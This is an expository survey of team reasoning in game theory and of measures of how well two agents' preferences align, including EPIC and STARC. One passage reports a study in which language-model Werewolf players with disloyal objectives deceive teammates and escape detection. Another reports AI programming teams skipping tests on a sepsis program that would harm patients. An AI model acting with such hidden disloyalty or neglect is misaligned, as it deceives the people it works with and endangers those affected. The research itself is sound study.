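According to Gold, Elisabeth Pacherie argues that both accounts require too much thinking about other people's minds to explain how young children cooperate, and prefers Bacharach's theory. Gold and Sugden propose that collective intentions are the intentions people form through team reasoning. Critics reply that people often form such intentions spontaneously. Gold answers that "reasoning" here means the goal and logic behind the behaviour, which people may follow without conscious deliberation.

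### The Hi-Lo game, premise by premise

Suppose the two robots at the fuel depot must each push one of two doors, and cannot communicate. If both push the first door, each gets two litres of fuel. If both push the second, each gets one litre. If they push different doors, neither opens. Taking litres as payoffs, this is the Hi-Lo game:

| | Robot B: Hi | Robot B: Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A: Hi** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
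| **Robot A: Lo** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) finds the same structure in football when one player can pass left or right, a teammate can run left or right, and a shot from the left is more likely to score.

Almost everyone thinks the answer is obvious, but it does not follow from the premises of standard game theory:

1. The robots have the same payoff in every outcome, and both prefer two Hi choices to two Lo choices, and either of these to a mismatch.
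2. Each robot chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given what it believes the other will do.
3. Premises 1 and 2 are common knowledge.

Let *p* be the probability Robot A assigns to B choosing Hi. The expected payoff is 2*p* for Hi and 1 − *p* for Lo, so A should choose Hi if *p* is greater than 1/3 and Lo if it is less. To find *p*, A has to work out what B will do. But B is in the same position, and should choose Hi if it thinks the probability that A will do so is greater than 1/3. The premises don't provide a value for *p*. Both robots choosing Hi is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Lo.

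Choosing Hi is better for B only if A chooses it too, which is what we were trying to establish. So we can't conclude that B will choose Hi just because it is better for both of them.

Caring about each other would not help the players. Colman and colleagues consider a player who gives a weight of 60% to her own payoff and 40% to the other player's. If both players choose Hi, the outcome is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 to her, as before. Every other outcome also keeps its value, because the two payoffs were already equal. Concern for others can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a game in which cooperating is best, but it leaves Hi-Lo unchanged.

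Colman and colleagues also reject the idea that a player could simply start with a belief, such as *p* = 0.75. If that belief made Hi the rational choice for A, B could work this out and would choose Hi for certain, so 0.75 would be wrong. This argument does not rule out *p* = 1, but *p* = 0 is equally consistent, so consistency gives no reason to favour Hi.

Team reasoning replaces premise 2. In Gold and Sugden's version, each player identifies with the group and wants to maximize its payoff, and both facts are common knowledge. If one combination of actions is uniquely best for the group, each player should do her part in it. A team reasoner compares all four cells of the table, while an individual reasoner compares only her own two actions. The best combination is for both players to choose Hi, so the team reasoner chooses Hi without needing to estimate *p* first.

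Karpus and Radzvilas (2014), in *Team Reasoning and a Rank-Based Function of Team's Interests*, stress that team reasoning is not a change in anyone's payoffs. If we replace each player's payoff with the team's average, the Hi-Lo table stays the same and still has both equilibria. So even if we knew all of two agents' preferences, including all their concern for each other, we could not tell whether they would reason as a team.

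### Identification or assurance

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how people come to reason as "we". In a review also called *Team Reasoning*, Karpus and Gold (2016) liken Bacharach's view to the drawing that people see either as a goblet or as two faces. In his view, a person sees a decision as a problem for "me" or for "us" without consciously choosing between them, and team reasoning follows from identifying with the group.

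Bacharach thought a game's payoffs could influence whether players identify with each other as a team. In his view, they are more likely to do so when some equilibrium is worse for everyone than another outcome, as in both Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They are less likely to do so when a player could gain by double-crossing a cooperative partner, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Hi-Lo. Belonging to the same social group, sharing a fate or meeting face to face can also lead people to identify with each other.

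Sugden treats team reasoning as something a person may choose to endorse. A person needs some confidence that the others see themselves as members of the team before she can see herself as one. She also needs assurance that they have committed themselves to team reasoning before she acts on it. Public acts of commitment or long experience of how people behave can provide this assurance. Team play must also benefit every member.

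Bacharach's and Sugden's accounts of team reasoning can lead to different choices when a partner is unreliable. Suppose a player in Conitzer and Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma knows that the other player will defect. If she cooperates, her own payoff falls from 1 to 0, but the average payoff rises from 1 to 2. On Bacharach's account, a team reasoner adopts the group's goal as her own, so she will cooperate if that goal is to maximize the average payoff. On Sugden's account, she will defect because she has no assurance that the other player will cooperate and would gain nothing by cooperating herself.

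Sugden's version protects people from exploitation, but it brings back a milder form of the Hi-Lo puzzle. Each player is ready to do her part if the other is, so each needs a reason to think the other is ready. The payoffs do not provide that reason, so Sugden looks for it in commitments and experience.

Neither theorist thinks that rationality requires people to reason as a team. In their view, goals always belong to some agent, so we must settle whose goals they are before we can ask which agent would best achieve them. The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed, arguing that a person should act as part of whichever unit best serves her own goals. Karpus and Gold ask why personal goals should have priority once we accept that groups can also be agents. Hurley's proposal is also more convincing for Hi-Lo than for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where someone who expects her partner to cooperate can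 serve her own goals better by defecting.

### What should a team maximise?

Any sensible objective for the team favours Hi in the Hi-Lo game. The choice of objective matters more when the members' interests partly clash. Bacharach required, at minimum, that a team rank one outcome above another if the first Pareto-dominates the second. This does not settle how to rank outcomes that favour different members, and many papers on team reasoning assume that the team maximises the average payoff.

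Karpus and Radzvilas object to the average, using an altered Prisoner's Dilemma in which the row player gains more than usual from exploiting the column player:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players' average payoff is 2 if both cooperate and 2.5 if only the column player does. A team that maximised the average would therefore have the column player accept her worst outcome so that the row player could get his best. Karpus and Radzvilas think nobody would willingly join a team on these terms.

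They also object that an average, like any welfare total, depends on an exchange rate between the players' units. If we multiply the row player's payoffs by 0.6, the average becomes 1.6 if both cooperate and 1.5 if only one does, so the team's best outcome changes.

Sugden's alternative is mutual benefit. An outcome is mutually beneficial if each player gets more than she could guarantee herself and every player's participation is necessary. Karpus and Radzvilas turn a similar idea into a function, described by Karpus and Gold. They rescale each player's payoffs so that the worst is 0 and the best is 100. For each outcome, they then calculate each player's gain over the level she can guarantee herself, and the smaller gain is the outcome's mutual benefit. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation raises the row player from 20 to 40 and the column player from about 33 to 67, so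 the mutual benefit is 20. No other outcome benefits both players, so the team should cooperate.

Rescaling makes the answer independent of the units, but it also relies on an assumption about how to compare people, namely that the gap between best and worst is equally important for both players. Mutual benefit alone does not solve Hi-Lo either. If both players choose Lo, each gets 1, which is more than the 0 that either action guarantees her, so that outcome is mutually beneficial too. A team needs a further rule, such as seeking the greatest mutual benefit, to settle on Hi.

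Gold points out in favour of the average that it can explain why a member might sacrifice herself for her team. Karpus and Radzvilas accept that people make such sacrifices for those they love, but hold that the payoffs should include this motive before anyone starts to reason as a team.

### Two rival explanations

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed in 1988 that rational players follow payoff dominance, the principle of choosing an equilibrium that is better for every player than any other. This principle recommends Hi. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, objects that game theorists added the principle only to choose between equilibria, whereas team reasoning explains why players would follow it. Team reasoning requires an extra assumption, that the players identify with the group. But it also applies more widely, because payoff dominance can only select an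 equilibrium and therefore cannot recommend cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Cognitive hierarchy theory keeps individual reasoning and drops the premise that the players' rationality is common knowledge. In the usual version, "level-0" players choose at random. Level-1 players assume everyone else is at level 0 and choose the best response, level-2 players assume everyone else is at level 1, and so on. Against a random player in Hi-Lo, the expected payoff is 1 for Hi and 0.5 for Lo. A level-1 player therefore chooses Hi, and a level-2 player expects this and also chooses Hi.

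So everyone above level 0 chooses Hi without thinking about "us". This makes the Hi-Lo game a poor test of team reasoning, even though people are very good at the game. In one set of experiments that Gold cites, 54 of 56 people chose Hi.

### Testing team reasoning

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) used games in which the two theories make different predictions. In one game, two people each chose one of four options and got nothing unless their choices matched. A match on any of three options paid each person 10, and a match on the fourth paid each person 9. The three options worth 10 had no labels or positions to help people tell them apart.

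A level-1 player never chooses the 9, because its expected payoff against a random partner is 9 × ¼ = 2.25, compared with 2.5 for each 10. Players at higher levels avoid it too. A team reasoner sees that if both players aim for a 10, they will match only a third of the time, for an expected payoff of 3.33, whereas they are certain to get 9 if both choose the 9.

The experiment in Amsterdam strongly supported team reasoning, and the one in Nottingham supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Karpus and Gold report that the difference may come from tasks with words that participants also did. In Amsterdam these tasks involved picking the odd one out, while in Nottingham they left more room for picking a favourite. Participants may have carried these habits over to the games with numbers. If so, the Amsterdam result may partly reflect practice at spotting odd ones out, which would make it weaker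 evidence that people were thinking as a team.

In *Focal Points Revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) tested team reasoning against best responses to random play. Karpus and Gold, citing an earlier version, say that its games could produce losses as well as gains and that the results favoured team reasoning.

Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Sugden ran a similar test in 2013, in which pairs of people tried to choose the same slice of a pie. Karpus and Gold give the results for 11 games. In each game, Faillo and colleagues expected team reasoners to choose the slice that differed from the other two, and it was the most popular choice in seven games. Four of the games were:

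| Payoffs for matching on slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 (the odd one out) | Chose slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 11, 11 | 96% |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 18% |
| 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 9, 9 | 74% |
| 9, 12 | 12, 9 | 10, 11 | 73% |

The two players receive identical payoffs in every outcome of the first two games, yet the share who chose slice 3 fell from 96% in the first to 18% in the second. In the second game, two players who both chose slice 3 would each have received 9 for certain, while a pair guessing between the other slices would have averaged only 5 each. Karpus and Gold conclude that closely aligned payoffs did not predict team reasoning in these games.

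They suggest that a team might first rule out any outcome that both players like less than another, and then look for an odd one out among the rest. This would explain why so few people chose slice 3 in the second game, and it fits three more of the 11 games than the original prediction. But it implies that team reasoners would avoid the 9 in Bardsley and colleagues' game, which is hard to reconcile with the Amsterdam result.

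Colman and colleagues studied games in which the best outcome for the team is not an equilibrium. They asked 81 people, mostly students, to play five games with three strategies each for money. In Game 1, each player earned £8 if both chose the team strategy and £6 if both chose the equilibrium strategy, but a player could earn £9 by choosing the third strategy if her partner chose the team strategy.

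| Game | Chose team strategy | Chose equilibrium strategy | Chose third strategy | Best response to a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 53% | 15% | 32% | Third |
| **2** | 57% | 40% | 4% | Equilibrium |
| **3** | 56% | 5% | 40% | Team or third |
| **4** | 86% | 7% | 6% | Team |
| **5** | 54% | 46% | 0% | Equilibrium |

In every game, more than half of the players chose the team strategy, and at least three quarters of those who did expected their partner to do the same. Those who expected this could have earned more, given that expectation, by choosing something else, so they were not simply trying to maximise their own earnings.

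But they may not all have been team reasoners. The team strategy was most popular in Game 4, the only game in which it was also the single best response to a random partner. Sugden suggested that a mixture of 50% team reasoners, 40% level-1 players and 10% random players could produce results like these. Players in such a mixture would choose the team strategy about 53% of the time in Games 1, 2 and 5 and 93% of the time in Game 4, which is close to what happened, though they would also choose it 73% of the time in Game 3. Another possible explanation is that players cared about the other player's earnings. Gold argues that games like these cannot separate this concern from team reasoning, so games with equal payoffs are a better test.

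The same people responded to four stories, each with one option that was best for the pair and another that was best for the individual. The share who chose the best option for the pair was 59% when the story was about raising money for charity and 49% when it was about raising money for a campaign, but only 23% for a prize draw and 22% for a game of poker. In every case, the players kept the money themselves. This fits Bacharach's view that how people see a situation affects how they reason, although a story about charity may simply make people more generous.

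To test identification more directly, Bacharach and Gerardo Guerra made the low-paying option in a Hi-Lo game stand out, so that people would not all choose Hi anyway. Gold describes the result of their small pilot as modest support for team reasoning.

### Teammates with different aims

Being on a team can also mean only that someone put you on it, which guarantees none of the relations described so far. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Even More Deception* by having AI language models play Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Two of the eight players are Werewolves, and the other six, including a Seer and a Doctor, form the Village team. Each night the Werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Doctor protects one player. Each day the players talk and then vote on whom to exile. The Village wins if it eliminates both Werewolves, and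 the Werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

Fauchard and colleagues changed the objective of one player at a time without changing its role or team. A benevolent player's objective was for its team to win, an individualistic player's was only to stay alive, and a malevolent player's was for its own team to lose. The researchers tested four models and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective.

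When every player was benevolent, the Village won about 71% of games. One individualistic villager reduced this by about 14 percentage points on average, although the difference was statistically significant for only a few combinations of model and role. The largest drop was 37 points, and the Doctor was the most damaging individualist for every model. Doctors running on Google's Gemma model protected themselves 15% of the time when benevolent and 70% when individualistic. Individualistic villagers were still not significantly more likely to survive.

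A malevolent player did significant damage in every Village role. A malevolent Seer did the most, reducing the Village's win rate by as much as 57 points. These Seers built trust with real information, then used that trust to accuse innocent players.

Individualistic Werewolves were harder to tell apart from loyal ones, even by their private reasoning. The rules of the game help explain this, because a Werewolf can survive to the end only if its team wins, while a villager can survive a game that its team loses.

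The other players rarely noticed a disloyal teammate. Twice a day, Fauchard and colleagues asked them whether anyone was secretly pursuing an objective that did not fit its role, and more than 90% of the time they said no. The disloyal players' private reasoning differed clearly from that of loyal players, but their public statements were much the same. Disloyalty may be especially hard to spot in Werewolf, since players already expect some of the others to lie.

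### Teammates who keep to their own part

Agents can also share an objective and still fail, as a team, to make sure it is met. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a manager divided a programming job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers. All the agents worked towards the same goals.

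In one job, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose a compromise.

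With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models.

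Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group is less likely to deal with a problem than it would be alone. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Across the models, allowing for these differences reduced the gap from 24 points to 4. In the news job, however, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

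Having the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably close the gap. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, and worked best when the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements. The document seems to have helped mainly by making the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

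The programmers had some reason to behave as they did, since developers train AI agents to follow instructions closely and an agent that goes beyond its assigned task can also cause harm. In Marschak and Radner's terms, the manager chose rules for the whole team but left out an important action, testing the finished program. A programmer that asked "what should we do?" might have seen that somebody should test it. But team reasoning clearly settles what to do only when one combination of actions is better than all the others, and with eight similar programmers, there are eight equally good ways to assign the job. This may partly explain why naming a lead worked better than making everyone responsible.

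## Measuring how similar two agents' preferences are

Common-payoff games and constant-sum games are the extremes of agreement between two agents, and most interactions fall somewhere between them. In 2021 the AI researcher Alex Turner asked how to measure where a game falls in this range. Turner wanted a measure that is highest for common-payoff games, lowest for constant-sum games, and unchanged when either agent's payoffs are rescaled. It might need to give a separate value for each agent's alignment with the other, because one agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma may always cooperate while the other always defects. It would probably also depend on the strategies the agents play, because incentives can differ from one part of a payoff table to another. Each measure people suggested in reply meets some of these requirements but not others.

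### Payoff correlation

One suggestion was to use the correlation between the agents' payoffs. It is positive if outcomes that are better than average for one agent tend to be better than average for the other. Let *p*(*s*) be the weight we give to outcome *s*, with weights that add up to 1, and let *ū*₁ and *ū*₂ be the agents' weighted average payoffs. The payoff correlation is

*r* = Σ *p*(*s*)(*u*₁(*s*) − *ū*₁)(*u*₂(*s*) − *ū*₂) / √[Σ *p*(*s*)(*u*₁(*s*) − *ū*₁)² × Σ *p*(*s*)(*u*₂(*s*) − *ū*₂)²].

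In Conitzer and Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent's average payoff is 2 if all four outcomes have equal weight.

| Outcome | Agent 1's payoff minus 2 | Agent 2's payoff minus 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Only agent 1 cooperates** | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| **Only agent 2 cooperates** | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| **Both defect** | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The products add up to −6, and the squares in each agent's column add up to 10. The equal weights cancel, so *r* = −6/√(10 × 10) = −0.6.

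Kelley and Thibaut's index of correspondence equals the payoff correlation when both people's outcomes vary by the same amount. This happens in Ahmad and Bouke's cleaning problem, where both measures are −0.8. Rescaling one person's payoffs changes the index but not the correlation, so only the correlation meets Turner's requirement.

The correlation can also differ between games of the same type. With equal weights, it is negative in every symmetric two-action Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can be anywhere between −1 and 0. Suppose the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 10, mutual cooperation gives 5.1, mutual defection gives 4.9 and cooperating alone gives 0. The correlation is then −0.999, because the agents are mostly competing over who exploits whom. If the four payoffs are instead 3.1, 3, 0.1 and 0, the correlation is only −0.07.

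One of Turner's objections to this measure was that it is the same in both directions. Suppose Alice and Bob each pick a whole number from 0 to 10. Alice's payoff is the sum of the two numbers, and Bob's is his own number minus hers. Bob helps Alice when he does what is best for himself, but Alice harms Bob when she does what is best for herself. The two effects cancel, so the correlation is 0, the same as for two people whose choices have nothing to do with each other.

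### How much one agent does for the other

Turner accepted an answer from another AI researcher, Vanessa Kosoy. Suppose A plays strategy α and B plays strategy β. B's alignment with A is

(*u*_A(α, β) − worst) / (best − worst),

where "worst" and "best" are the lowest and highest payoffs B could have given A while A kept to α. If A cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, B can give A either 3 or 0. B therefore scores 1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting and 0.7 for cooperating with a probability of 70%. A has a separate score, so this measure can differ by direction.

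The ratio is undefined if nothing B does affects A. This happens in the constant-sum version of Schelling's story when Holmes chooses his station by tossing a fair coin, since he then has an even chance of winning whatever Moriarty does. Turner suggested giving Moriarty a score of 1 in such cases. Kosoy preferred to leave the score undefined, because it would be just as reasonable to call Moriarty completely opposed.

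The formula doesn't use B's own payoffs, so B can score 1 even in a constant-sum game by losing on purpose. The AI researcher Rohin Shah asked what B's payoffs would mean if B tried to minimize them. Turner replied that agents can have preferences without pursuing them rationally. But pursuing a goal badly is different from pursuing its opposite. If payoffs already include an agent's concern for others, then someone who is glad to lose has different payoffs from those in the table, and so is playing a different game. The formula makes better sense if B's listed payoffs are only material.

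A commenter called gjm made the more basic objection that alignment is a property of agents and their incentives, while Kosoy's formula rates what B did on one occasion, which can be good or bad for A but not aligned. We could try to rate an AI system's alignment with us by treating its whole program as one strategy and everything it ever does as one game. But a high score would then mean only that its behaviour turned out well for us, which is what we wanted to begin with.

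gjm suggested looking instead at how B would score if it always played its best response. In a common-payoff game B would score 1, and in a constant-sum game 0. But B would also score 0 in every Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting is best for B and worst for A. This would put the Prisoner's Dilemma at the same extreme as pure conflict, although both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

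### Comparing two rankings of actions

Rafael Harth replied with another proposal, which ranks B's actions twice, once by how good they are for B and once by how good they are for A, assuming both times that A chooses second. B's alignment with A is the similarity of the two rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A will defect whatever B does. If B cooperates, B gets 0 and A gets 4. If B defects, each gets 1. The two rankings are therefore opposite, and B's alignment with A is −1.

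Harth considered ranking actions by how B would actually decide instead of by B's payoffs, but rejected the idea because of cases like this one. A powerful AI and a human can each steal from the other. If the AI steals, it gains 2 and the human loses 10. If the human steals, the AI kills them, an outcome worth −100 to the human. The AI therefore steals and the human does not. If the human then becomes as powerful as the AI and can also gain 2 by stealing, while the AI loses 10, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and under some decision theories both would refrain from stealing. By a measure based on decisions, the AI would have become aligned with the human, even though only the human's power had changed. The measure based on payoffs gives −1 both before and after.

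This measure captures direction and describes incentives, but it is coarse. When B has only two actions and is not indifferent between them, the rankings either match or are opposite. A Prisoner's Dilemma therefore scores −1 whether the temptation to defect is tiny or huge.

### Turning a distance into a score

Sourbut and colleagues start from the distance between two utility functions. They use it to compare an AI agent with the person it acts for, and call the result individual alignment, but the calculation works for any two agents with preferences over the same outcomes. It has three steps:

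1. Subtract each agent's average utility from all its utilities, so that adding a constant makes no difference.
2. Divide each list of numbers by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares. Multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number then makes no difference either.
3. Find the length of the difference between the two lists. This is 0 for identical preferences and 2 for opposite ones, so take 1 minus half of it.

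For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first step gives (1, −2, 2, −1) and (1, 2, −2, −1), with the outcomes in the same order as in the table. Each list has a length of √10, or about 3.16, so the second step gives (0.32, −0.63, 0.63, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.63, −0.63, −0.32). The difference between these lists has a length of about 1.79, and 1 − 1.79/2 is about 0.11.

With this choice of average and length, the score depends only on the payoff correlation. The squared distance between two lists of length 1 is 2 − 2*r*, so

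individual alignment = 1 − √((1 − *r*)/2).

The score and the correlation contain the same information, but the two scales are spaced differently:

| Payoff correlation | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual alignment** | 0 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |

A score of 0.29 therefore means that the preferences are unrelated, not that they mostly conflict. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has no correlation with anyone, but Sourbut and colleagues' rules give it a list of zeros, which produces a score of 0.5 with any agent that does have preferences. It therefore scores higher than an agent that cares about unrelated things.

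Sourbut and colleagues allow other measures of length if they are strictly convex, which ensures that only exact opposites are the full distance apart. Adding up absolute values instead of squares does not meet this requirement. Suppose agent 1 cares only whether outcome 1 or outcome 2 happens, with utilities (1, −1, 0, 0), and agent 2 cares only about outcomes 3 and 4, with utilities (0, 0, 1, −1). Dividing each list by its new length of 2 and subtracting one from the other gives (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which also has a length of 2. The agents would therefore score 0, as if they had opposite preferences.

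### Which outcomes should count?

All these calculations used equal weights, so adding outcomes to a game can change its score, even ones that nobody would choose. Suppose each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also set fire to the depot, which gives both agents −10 whatever the other does. Starting a fire is worse for an agent than cooperating or defecting, unless the other agent starts one, in which case all three actions give it −10. Or suppose each robot in the Hi-Lo game can give away its fuel reserve instead of pushing a door, so that it loses 10 and the other robot gains 10. If both do this, the transfers cancel. Giving away fuel is always worse for a robot than pushing either door.

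| Game | Payoff correlation | Individual alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | −0.6 | 0.11 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma with fire** | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| **Hi-Lo** | 1 | 1 |
| **Hi-Lo with giving away fuel** | −0.98 | 0.005 |

The new actions move the scores most of the way across the scale, even though the agents have no reason to choose either one. In the first game, the agents' agreement that fire is bad outweighs their disagreement about everything else.

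A mixed-motive game can have any correlation strictly between −1 and 1, depending on the weights. Every such game has a pair of outcomes that the agents rank the same way and a pair that they rank in opposite ways. Putting nearly all the weight on the first pair brings *r* close to 1, and putting it on the second brings *r* close to −1. Moving the weight gradually from one pair to the other takes *r* through every value in between. As long as every outcome has some weight, *r* is 1 only if the agents have identical preferences and −1 only if they have opposite ones, whatever the weights are.

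Sourbut and colleagues give every outcome some weight so that the score does not depend on the agents' abilities. Counting only equilibria can also make the correlation undefined or misleading. It is undefined in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one equilibrium. In the mixed-motive version of Schelling's story, the equilibria are the two ways of meeting, which give Holmes and Moriarty payoffs of 2 and 1 or 1 and 2. The correlation across these two outcomes is −1, although both men want to meet. With equal weights on all four outcomes, it is 0.64.

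Unlikely outcomes can also become likely. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a machine that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The machine goes to A, as the user wants. But if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. A score based only on what usually happens would miss this disagreement.

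The argument for concentrating on likely outcomes is that a score should help us predict what the agents will do, and their views on burning down the depot may be of little use for that. Rare outcomes also pose a practical problem when a machine has learned its preferences from data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the learned values are inaccurate for situations unlike those in the training data.

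Gleave and colleagues recommend comparing preferences across everything that could plausibly happen, leaving out what is impossible or very unlikely. This seems a reasonable default, but how much weight each outcome should get depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone predicting how two agents will behave in a familiar setting can concentrate on likely outcomes, but someone deciding whether to trust a machine in new settings needs to cover a wider range.

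A similarity score means little unless its author states the weights. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026), a working paper on coordination, makes this a requirement for experiments. It warns that goals an experimenter has labelled as opposed may not be negatively correlated across the states that agents can reach.

### EPIC: comparing rewards step by step

In many tasks, an agent takes a long series of actions that could go in too many ways to list. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error, handles such tasks with a reward function. This function gives a number *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for each step, or transition, in which the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and ends up in state *s*′. The agent tries to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9,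 each reward counts for 90% as much as it would have one step earlier.

Two agents' rewards can differ at every step and still favour the same policies, so the correlation between their rewards over all transitions is not a reliable measure of how similar their preferences are. If we choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to every reward, the additions cancel over time except for an amount that depends only on the starting state. This is called potential shaping, and designers use it to give a machine hints that make a task easier to learn.

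For example, suppose a robot moves between a field and a depot and gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends at the depot. If γ = 0.9, we can shape this reward using a potential of −10 at the depot and 0 in the field.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after EPIC's adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Field to field** | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Field to depot** | 1 | −8 | 0.5 |
| **Depot to field** | 0 | 10 | −0.5 |
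| **Depot to depot** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

A robot that starts in the field, goes to the depot and stays there earns a discounted total of 10 under both the original and shaped rewards, and the totals also match for every other route from the field. But with equal weights, the correlation between the two rewards is −0.62, which makes them look like opposing goals.

Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes the shaping before comparing the rewards. It replaces each reward with

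*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)],

where E is an average over states *S* and *S*′ and actions *A* drawn at random. The first term in the brackets cancels any potential at the state where the step ends, the second cancels any potential at the state where it begins, and the third cancels any constant. In the example, this turns both columns of rewards into the same list. EPIC then takes the correlation *r* of the adjusted rewards and gives a distance of √((1 − *r*)/2). This is the quantity that Sourbut and colleagues' score subtracts from 1, so the two measures share a scale, running in opposite directions.

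Gleave and colleagues also proved a result about regret, which here is how much worse off one agent would be, by its own reward function *R*_A, if it followed the best policy for *R*_B instead of its own best policy. This is at most

16*K* × ‖*R*_A‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖*R*_A‖ is the overall size of agent A's rewards. *K* is large if the weighting gives little weight to transitions that either agent's best policy often uses, so the choice of weights affects how useful this guarantee is.

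### What STARC guarantees

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue that EPIC's guarantee should not compare regret with ‖*R*_A‖. A reward function might assign a million points to a step that the environment makes impossible, while the best and worst policies differ by only one point. ‖*R*_A‖ would then be enormous, and the guarantee would allow the agent to follow the worst policy. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues instead compare regret with the difference between the best and worst totals the agent could actually get.

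STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of measures. Each one removes potential shaping and a kind of difference that EPIC leaves in. Suppose opening a valve is equally likely to fill a tank or leave it empty. One reward function gives 1 either way, and another gives 2 for a full tank and 0 for an empty one. The expected reward for opening the valve is 1 under both, so this difference can't affect which policy is better. After removing such differences, a STARC measure divides each reward function by its size and takes the distance between the results.

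Skalse and colleagues proved two properties of every STARC distance *d*. Write *J*₁(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under *R*₁, and *J*₂(π) for the same under *R*₂. If *R*₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

*J*₁(π₁) − *J*₁(π₂) ≤ *U* × (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) × *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂),

where *U* is a constant that does not depend on the reward functions. A small distance therefore guarantees that any change of policy that is an improvement under *R*₂ costs little under *R*₁. EPIC's original guarantee covered only the best policies. The other property is a matching lower limit, which means that a large distance guarantees that some such change is costly. It follows that the distance is 0 exactly when both reward functions rank all policies the same way. EPIC has neither property, and it can give a positive distance to reward functions that rank policies identically in every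 environment.

Gleave and colleagues showed that no distance between reward functions could provide a lower limit on regret in every environment. If the next state is always random, for example, all policies are equally good, so regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance relative to one environment. A STARC distance may therefore not apply if the environment changes, whereas EPIC's upper limit on regret can still hold.

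Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC measure that used the same kind of length. Measuring length by summing absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, although Sourbut and colleagues rule out that kind of length. A measure apparently doesn't need to give a neat scale from opposite to identical preferences to track regret well.

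In larger environments, the distance between reward functions must be estimated, and the estimates can be poor. In a simulation of a robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped version of itself was about 0.9, although the true distance was 0 and the maximum possible was 2. The estimates still put four reward functions in the expected order.

These guarantees concern a single decision-maker that uses one reward function in place of another. They cover how much a person might lose by handing a decision to a machine, but not what happens when both act. Skalse and colleagues leave settings with several agents to future work.

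### Missing data and missing rewards

EPIC's adjustment averages over many transitions, some of which may be missing from the available data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a grid of 100 squares. There are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions from one square to another, but an agent that can move only to neighbouring squares will make fewer than 400 of them. The paper proposes a measure that adds further averages to the adjustment so that it relies less on the missing transitions. In tests that included the video game StarCraft II, this measure was better than the older ones at recognising reward functions that came from the same agent.

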